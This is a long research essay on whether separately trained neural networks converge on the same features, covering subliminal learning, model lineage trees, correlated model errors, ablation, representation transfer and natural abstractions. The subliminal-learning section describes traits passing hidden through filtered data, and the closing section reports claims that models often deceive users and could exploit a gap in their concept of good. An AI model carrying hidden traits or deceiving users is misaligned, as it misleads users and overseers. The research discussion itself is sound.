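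The straight-line test cannot show whether two networks have the same features. Suppose a network has two units, which respond to x and −x, and its output is the first activation minus the second. The output is always x. A second network is identical except that the two units are swapped. If we average the two networks' weights, every weight is zero, so the output is always zero. The networks fail the test even though they have the same features.

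Models that pass the test can still share features that are not homologous. Both copies inherited a feature if it existed before they split, but if it formed afterwards, it arose separately in each, though the weights they inherited may have made it likely. Researchers who save a network's weights during training can check which happened, whereas biologists rarely have such a complete record of an ancestor.

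### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these sequences came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to the trait. The student picked up the preference mainly when it and the teacher started from the same weights.

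The kernel K, which measures how a step that changes one output also changes another, suggests why. Suppose that a small training step makes the teacher favour owls. The step also slightly changes its tendency to write each number, according to how strongly that number is coupled to owls in K. A student that learns to copy these changes then changes its own preference for owls in proportion to

sum over all numbers of (teacher's coupling × student's coupling)

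Suppose there are only three numbers, and the teacher's couplings are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1.

| Student | Student's couplings | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights as the teacher | 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Unrelated couplings | 0.2, 0.3, 0 | 0 |
| Partly similar couplings | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.06 |

If the weights are the same, every product is a square and so is never negative, which means the student cannot move away from owls. If the couplings are unrelated, the positive and negative products tend to cancel. The last row is possible if separately trained networks develop some similar couplings from similar text.

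*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must share their starting weights, on the assumption that similar data alone do not produce the relevant structures. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start helps but is not necessary. They gave small Pythia models preferences for particular animals, then trained students on numbers those models generated. Control students trained on numbers from models without the added preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical increase when it did.

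| What the teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing trained weights mattered much more than sharing random ones. Tang and colleagues also retrained a Pythia model from its original random weights, using the same data order but different hardware. Preferences passed between the retrained model and the original only about as strongly as between models with different data orders. This fits Frankle and colleagues' finding that most networks can still diverge from a shared random start.

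In another family, OLMo, the median increase was 2.1 points for models with the same random starting weights but different training text, and 3.4 points for models with the same text but different starting weights. Shared text can therefore matter at least as much as shared starting weights.

The signal also lies partly in the overall frequencies of the numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. It is unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if the teacher likes owls, the experiment cannot distinguish a transferred preference from a stronger tendency to mention owls.

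Subliminal learning is a poor test of ancestry because it can be strong from one model to another but weak in reverse. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a small Pythia model passed its animal preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Teachers and students derived from the same model had no consistent advantage in this setting. Excluding the probabilities for animal names greatly reduced the effect, so much of it is easier to explain than learning a preference from numbers.

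### Reconstructing family trees

When developers do not disclose a model's origins, researchers can try to infer them. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. They treated prompts as genes and the tokens that a model writes next as variants of those genes. If one model writes each token with probability p and another with probability q, their similarity is

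similarity = sum of (p × q) ÷ √(sum of p² × sum of q²)

and the genetic distance is −log(similarity). Suppose that one model completes a prompt with "the" 80 per cent of the time and "a" 20 per cent, while another does so 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Their similarity is 0.94. A model that always writes "an" has a similarity of zero with both. In practice, Yax and colleagues found that 128 prompts, each repeated 32 times, gave a good balance between cost and accuracy.

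The method mostly recovered the known families among 111 open and 45 closed models. With math prompts, the tree for five descendants of Mistral 7B exactly matched their documented history. With programming prompts, it had the right branching but put the root in the wrong place. The method also puts every model at the tip of a branch, although Mistral 7B is still in use and belongs at a fork. Biologists' methods assume that the common ancestors are not among the species being compared.

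A more serious problem is that the tree groups models by similar outputs, which can come from shared training data as well as shared descent. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models appeared close together in the tree, and Yax and colleagues attribute this to the models' training on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

The same objection applies to *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compared 305 models from 153 organisations. The paper turned each model's answers to 600 prompts into a short list of numbers, which it called the model's DNA. The list is closer to a phenotype, since two unrelated models that behave alike will have similar "DNA" by definition. The method suggested relationships that nobody had documented, but confirming them would require training records or weights.

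Two methods from 2026 look for more specific traces of descent. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, compare the weights of a supposed parent and child to test whether the difference accounts for the knowledge the child lost or changed. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, need only the probabilities each model gives to chosen texts. Suppose developers fine-tune a base model (train it further) on legal questions to make model A, then fine-tune A on recipes to make model B. B gives higher probabilities than A only to the recipes, but higher probabilities than the base model to both kinds of text. A is therefore the more likely parent, and the direction of the change shows that B came later.

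This method correctly identified 74 per cent of parents in 25 small trees when it had access to the actual training examples, compared with 13 to 17 per cent for guessing. But the researchers knew the base model and the fine-tuning tasks, and no model was missing from any tree. Developers also merge models by combining their weights, and a tree cannot represent a model with two parents.

The best evidence of descent can come from weights that have no function. Tang and colleagues wanted to use three published Pythia models that supposedly had the same data order as the original but different starting weights. But in the files saved after the first training step, the starting weights were identical to the original's. Some rows of each model's embedding table belong to no real token, so training only shrinks them and leaves their direction unchanged. In the finished models, these rows still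 pointed in the same directions as after the first step, with a cosine above 0.999999997, which confirmed that the models had trained from those weights. Neither the task nor the text can explain this match. Biologists also value DNA without a function as evidence of descent, because selection does not make it converge.

### How many models is a hundred models?

In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein explained why related species are not independent data. Suppose 40 species belong to two old groups of 20, one with large brains and long lives and the other with small brains and short lives. Brain size and lifespan are strongly correlated across the 40 species, but each trait may have changed only once, when the groups separated. Felsenstein proposed comparing differences between relatives, because each difference reflects a separate stretch of evolution. Barton and Harvey compared evolutionary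 changes in brain parts for this reason.

Language models have the same problem. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, predicted the test results of models from a collection of 2,934. Adding information about which models descended from which raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. A descendant's result can be partly predicted from its relatives' results, so it adds less information than a result from an unrelated model.

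We can calculate how much less. Suppose that n measurements each have variance s², and that every pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent measurements has a variance of s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 models with an average correlation of 0.5, this is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about 2.

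| Number of models | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If every pair of models has the same correlation r, the effective number of independent models cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, however many we add. Adding a model from a new family raises the effective number much more than adding one from an existing family. For example, 100 models in ten unrelated families of ten, with a correlation of 0.9 within each family, count as about 11 independent models.

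The formula measures only how precisely we know an average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead uses the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct models a group contains. For 100 models with a pairwise similarity of 0.5, the Vendi score is about 19. This figure and the formula's can both be right, because models can differ in many ways and still share an error that averaging does not remove.

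Tieman and Markou also avoided treating pairs of models as independent. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one unusual model affects many comparisons. To estimate uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled the models rather than the pairs. Mahner and colleagues compared 162 vision models, which form 13,041 pairs, also far more than the number of independent observations.

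We cannot tell from a correlation between models how much of it comes from descent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Part of this excess could arise without a shared origin, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one option attracted 60 per cent of errors and the other two 20 per cent each, independent models would agree 44 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

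In a larger set of 349 models, sharing a base architecture raised this agreement by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. An undisclosed common origin would explain this much better than similar training tasks would.

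Forecasting errors are even harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. At a correlation of 0.78, three models count as about 1.2 independent models when we average their forecasts. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which can itself make their errors correlate. For example, two models that always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors.

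If networks resemble one another because the task requires it, that resemblance is the universality we are looking for, and discounting it would be a mistake. The value of r should include only the resemblance that comes from shared descent or other shared ingredients, which a survey of existing models can rarely isolate.

### Counting inventions of architectures

The same difficulty arises when researchers count how often people invented an architecture's parts. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 traits that different research groups supposedly invented independently three to five times each. It lists five inventions of attention, and still four under a stricter rule that requires different fields of application and no shared authors.

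This rule does not establish independence. A vision researcher who reads a paper on translation and adapts its attention mechanism meets both conditions, but has copied the idea. Spiro concedes that researchers read one another's work and that the counts are upper limits. To count an invention as independent, we would need evidence that the inventors did not know of the earlier version, such as dated notes or the papers they cited.

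The list also includes only traits invented at least three times, so it cannot be used to estimate how often inventions recur without knowing how many traits appeared only once. Spiro calculates that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times more intense in AI than in biology, counting some 20 research groups as the AI lineages and millions of species as the biological ones. Most of this ratio comes from the difference in the number of lineages, and research groups that read one another's papers are not separate lineages in the way that species are.

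### A survey that counts origins

A better survey of learned features would count training runs from random weights. Suppose that researchers examine 60 models and find a feature in 48 of them, or 80 per cent. Their family tree shows the following:

| Group | Models | Models with the feature | Runs from random weights | Runs that produced the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's descendants | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
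| Model B's descendants | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Models trained from scratch | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 48 | 10 | 6 |

The feature arose in 6 of 10 runs. Model A had it before its 40 descendants split off, so all 40 count as one origin. Model B lacked it, but three of its descendants gained it during fine-tuning. If they were fine-tuned in separate runs, they count as three more origins, but researchers should report these separately from the other origins because all three started from B's weights.

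To establish these facts, the researchers would need weights saved before each split. They should check the starting weights directly, as Tang and colleagues did, rather than rely on the models' labels. If a closed model's origin is unknown, they can calculate the result twice, once counting the model as a separate origin and once as a relative. They should also decide in advance how similar two features must be to count as the same, and apply that standard to untrained networks.

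Ten separate runs may still share their text, tokeniser and architecture. To vary these, the researchers could train small models with every combination of three architectures, three tokenisers and three collections of text, using three seeds for each combination. This requires 81 runs, each with a separate origin. But however many seeds they used, they would have only three collections for testing whether the feature forms regardless of the text. Those collections would also need to differ, with no shared web pages or outputs from the same teacher model.

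## Does recurrence show that a feature matters?

Recurrence is some evidence that a feature matters, but it is weaker evidence in neural networks than in DNA. DNA with no function gradually changes, so a sequence that stays the same for tens of millions of years has probably been under selection. A feature may recur in separately trained networks simply because it is easy to learn. Even in DNA, biologists have struggled to show what some of the most conserved sequences are for.

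### The most conserved DNA

Mutations occur throughout the genome, and most of those in DNA without a function survive or disappear by chance. Gross (2007), in *Are “Ultraconserved” Genetic Elements Really Indispensable?*, describes the inference from conservation to function as a guiding principle for comparing genomes. A rough calculation shows why this inference usually works. The human and mouse lineages separated about 80 million years ago. If we assume that 70 per cent of the letters in functionless DNA still match, the chance that 200 letters in a row match is 0.7²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³¹. Even with three billion possible starting points, we would not expect to find one such stretch.

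Biologists found 481 DNA sequences that are identical in humans, mice and rats, and called them ultraconserved elements. *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned* (Elnitski and Ovcharenko, 2018) reports that the researchers who first noticed the matches suspected that human DNA had contaminated the mouse samples.

Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues (2007), in *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, tested whether mice need ultraconserved elements by deleting four of them, each in a separate line of mice. The researchers chose elements, between 222 and 731 letters long, that seemed likely to matter. All four could act as enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, and lay near genes whose loss or altered activity has marked effects. Yet all four lines were viable and fertile, with no critical abnormalities in growth, lifespan or metabolism.

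This is good evidence that a mouse can live without any one of the four elements, but weak evidence that the elements do nothing. Suppose that mice raise 40 young on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that mice missing one element raise 1 per cent fewer. Researchers would need nearly 10,000 mice with the element and as many without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In a simple model of selection, a variant with the same disadvantage would fall from half the population to less than 1 per cent in 500 generations.

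Later experiments did find effects, though subtler than death or infertility. In Elnitski and Ovcharenko's view, the idea that these enhancers are dispensable has been overturned. A survey described in *Long non-coding RNA in stem cell pluripotency and lineage commitment* (2019) tested hundreds of ultraconserved elements at a single stage of mouse development and found that almost half acted as enhancers in particular tissues.

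That still does not explain why every letter stays the same. *Abnormal Dosage of Ultraconserved Elements Is Highly Disfavored in Healthy Cells* (2014) points out that no known function, including that of an enhancer, requires such perfect conservation. It suggests that the two copies of each element in a cell may pair up and be compared. If mismatches harmed the cell, selection would preserve the sequence regardless of what else it did. So even when a conserved element has a known function, that function may not be why it is conserved.

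### Removing features from a network

Conservation is informative in DNA because sequences without a function steadily decay, but networks lack this steady decay. For example, the unused embedding rows in Pythia models kept their direction throughout training.

Separately trained networks can also develop the same feature even when it is of little use to them. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM whose number embeddings had the usual periodic spikes but barely separated numbers by their last digit.

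Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by removing it and measuring how much the loss rises. To find out whether recurring features matter more, they would have to compare the increase in loss from removing those features with the increase from removing features found in only one network. Mahner and colleagues found almost no link between how widely a dimension recurs and how much it contributes to a model's geometry, but they did not measure how the dimensions affect performance.

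The comparison would need to allow for how often each feature is active. Suppose one feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs, and removing it raises the loss on those inputs by 0.1. Another is active on 0.1 per cent of inputs, and removing it raises the loss on those inputs by 2. Averaged over all inputs, the loss rises by 0.01 for the common feature and 0.002 for the rare one. The common feature therefore appears five times as important, although the rare one matters 20 times as much when it is active. Networks tend to learn strong, common patterns first, so recurring features may often have the advantage of being active on more inputs.

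Redundancy causes the opposite error. If either of two features is enough for the right answer, removing just one does no damage, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a neuron can contribute to an answer even if the model gets the answer right without it. Researchers would therefore have to remove features in groups as well as one at a time.

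The stage at which researchers remove a feature also matters. Deleting a feature from a trained network is like damaging an adult brain, and shows what that network relies on. Ahituv and colleagues' mice lacked the deleted DNA from conception, so their development had a chance to compensate. The nearest equivalent in a network is to prevent a feature from forming during training, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT's grammatical attention pattern. If the network then learns to do the task equally well in another way, the task did not require the feature, even if a normally trained network does badly when the feature is deleted.

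### Moving a representation into another model

Another way to test whether a shared structure matters is to move it from one model to another and see whether the second can use it. *Plato’s Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with facts. A language model that reads "The capital of Germany is" normally answers "Berlin". The experiment replaced that model's activations at "Germany" with converted activations from another model at the word "France". The transfer worked if the answer changed to "Paris".

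The conversion was simple:

new activations = μ_B + s × R × (z − μ_A)

Here z is the list of activations from the donor model, and μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of the donor and recipient. R is a rotation, which may include a reflection, and s is a single number for the overall scale. The researchers calculated R and s directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models knew, then tested them on facts about other subjects. They used 20 pairings of 12 models, which ranged from 1.5 to 27 billion weights.

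Nine of the pairings were between models from the same family, such as two sizes of Llama, and these models may share more than their training text. The table lists these pairings separately.

| What replaced the recipient's activations | Median success rate |
|---|---|
| The recipient's own activations for the other subject | 55% |
| Converted activations from the same family (9 pairings) | 43% |
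| Converted activations from another family (11 pairings) | 40% |
| Controls, such as random rotations | at most 2.2% |

Whether the models belonged to the same family made little difference, so shared descent cannot explain most of the success, though training on similar text still could. Even the recipient model's own activations worked only 55 per cent of the time, and the converted ones worked about three-quarters as often.

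This transfer is better evidence than a similarity score that models use the shared structure, because the recipient used the other model's activations to retrieve an answer from its own weights. Conversions more flexible than a rotation rarely worked better. Because a rotation leaves relative distances unchanged, this also suggests that these models arrange the subjects of facts in much the same geometry. However, Cheng and colleagues chose the layers that gave the best transfer and tested only simple facts that both models could recall. They did not compare structure that recurs in many models with structure found in only one.

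Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, took the result to mean that networks are converging on "the same neurons" and that laboratories are spending billions of dollars on near-copies of one AI. The experiment does not support this, because a rotation can turn the activity of one neuron into a mixture of thousands. If the neurons were the same, reordering and rescaling them would be enough to align the networks. Earlier comparisons of language models found that individual neurons rarely match.

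### Do robust models agree?

Pixel changes that a person would hardly notice can often make an image network misclassify a picture. A network is adversarially robust if it resists such changes, usually because its developers included altered pictures in its training. In 2022 Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed that robust networks learn very similar representations whatever their architecture or random starting weights. If so, robustness would pick out the features that matter, and researchers could study one robust network to learn about the others.

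Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested whether more robust networks have more similar representations, using three image datasets and four measures of similarity. They found this pattern on the full ImageNet dataset, but on a smaller version of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, three of the four measures showed no significant trend.

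As robustness increased, however, the networks agreed less often on how to classify ordinary pictures. This disagreement came largely from how their final layers used the representations. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of each robust ImageNet network with a newly trained one, the networks agreed more often than ordinary networks did, even though they became less accurate. Robust networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, which gives them more chances to disagree, but this does not seem to be the main reason they disagreed.

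They also tested which features the networks relied on. They started with a picture of one thing, such as a dog, and altered it until one network represented it almost exactly as it represented a picture of something else, such as a fish. The altered picture should contain the fish features that this network uses, but not others that usually accompany them. If a second network also represents the altered picture like the fish, the two networks probably rely on similar features. More robust networks did better on this test for all three collections. Robust training therefore seems to make networks depend on more of the same features, but the networks can still reach different answers from those features.

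### Natural or merely convergent?

Some researchers treat recurrence as evidence about the world itself. The best-known proposal is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, from his post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, the hypothesis has two parts. The first is that the world can be summarised well, because only a little information about most systems matters far away from them. To predict how a gas will push a piston, for example, we need its temperature and pressure, but not the position of every molecule. The second is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

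*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that different systems often learn the same concepts, but attributes this to similar pressures and similar surroundings. Sharks and dolphins have similar body shapes for the same reason, but those shapes also depend on a backbone. Squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look quite different. Agreement between similar learners therefore does not establish that a concept is a feature of the world that very different learners would also find. *An Ontology of Representations* makes the related argument that current AI systems are converging on "the statistical signature of the human-scale world".

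The essay's main example is image classifiers, which agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples. But a barely visible change to a photograph can make a classifier confident that the apple is a toaster. Its concept of an apple therefore differs from ours in a way that ordinary photographs do not reveal. The essay also describes work by Stanislav Fort and a colleague, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once and required consistent answers. Changes that fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For instance, the attack that turned an elephant into a dinosaur coloured it green and added spikes.

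According to the essay, people and networks can learn similar concepts from photographs, but only if the network has a learning bias that makes it treat different scales alike. The strength of this example depends on how thorough the search for attacks was, because failing to find a change that looks meaningless to people does not prove that none exists.

A commenter on the essay questions whether the two hypotheses differ, arguing that the pressures to predict well and to use little time and memory apply to nearly every learner. If agents must share more than these pressures to agree, the natural abstraction hypothesis becomes weaker and less interesting. It predicts that agreement will survive large changes in senses, architecture and goals, while the convergent version predicts that much of it will disappear. Training networks on smells or echoes, as Bosch and colleagues propose, would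 help to test between them.

Other replies concern whether concepts depend on how a learner measures similarity. Colours that are close together in one colour system can be far apart in another, so which groups count as natural may depend on the system. Defenders of natural abstractions respond that information theory avoids this problem, because reversibly relabelling the data does not change how much one variable reveals about another. That is correct, but a learner with limited time may easily find a pattern in one format and miss it in another, so two learners with the same information can still form different concepts because of their learning biases.

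People are a difficult case for the strong version. In a reply to Wentworth's original post, a reader objected that people in different languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly identical. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone uses the same concepts. It is weaker against the claim that everyone could learn the same concepts, since people often pick up concepts from other languages and fields.

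### The concept of "good"

The dispute matters most for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on good values. If "good" is a natural abstraction, a capable model trained on human writing should learn something close to it, and the learned concept should remain reliable in unfamiliar situations. If the concept is only convergent, models and people may agree on ordinary cases but diverge when a model searches hard for the best plan.

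A model can agree with people about almost every plan and still choose a harmful one. Suppose that people would score 1,000 plans from 0 to 10, and that a model gives the same scores to 999 of them but wrongly gives one harmful plan an 11. Checking 20 plans at random would miss the error 98 per cent of the time, but choosing the plan with the highest score would always select the harmful one.

Gabriel Alfour and the researcher who writes as davidad take opposite sides in *Is there a natural abstraction of good*. Davidad thinks that leading models learned a natural abstraction of good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that this makes alignment much easier than he once expected. He thinks the most efficient way to become capable involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. He concedes that models often try to deceive their users, and compares them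 to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says current systems are "in the right basin", though he doesn't expect them to be flawless.

Alfour thinks that neither people nor models have found such an abstraction. If they had, it should help settle questions such as which constitutions are better or how to handle embryo selection, but he finds that models give contradictory answers that depend heavily on the prompt. This is a fair test of whether models apply a stable concept, but a weaker test of whether one exists. On the other side, davidad says that his confidence returned largely through talking to models. These conversations are poor evidence because the models learned from human writing about morality and may adapt to the person they are talking to.

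*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* leaves open which view is right, but raises the concern that more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, could exploit any gap between the model's concept of good and ours. One reply suggests that the human concept reflects our history as social primates living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, it could recur across human cultures and still be absent from intelligent aliens that lived like ants. Language models have no such history, but they learn from the writing of people who do, so their agreement with us cannot settle whether the concept is natural.

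Researchers could instead search for plans that one model rates extremely good, then ask people and separately trained models to judge them. If the ratings diverged as the search intensified, the shared concept would be fragile in the way the essay warns about. Continued agreement would be more reassuring, though less so if the models had learned from similar text. Even a robust concept would not guarantee good behaviour, because a model can represent what is good without acting on it.
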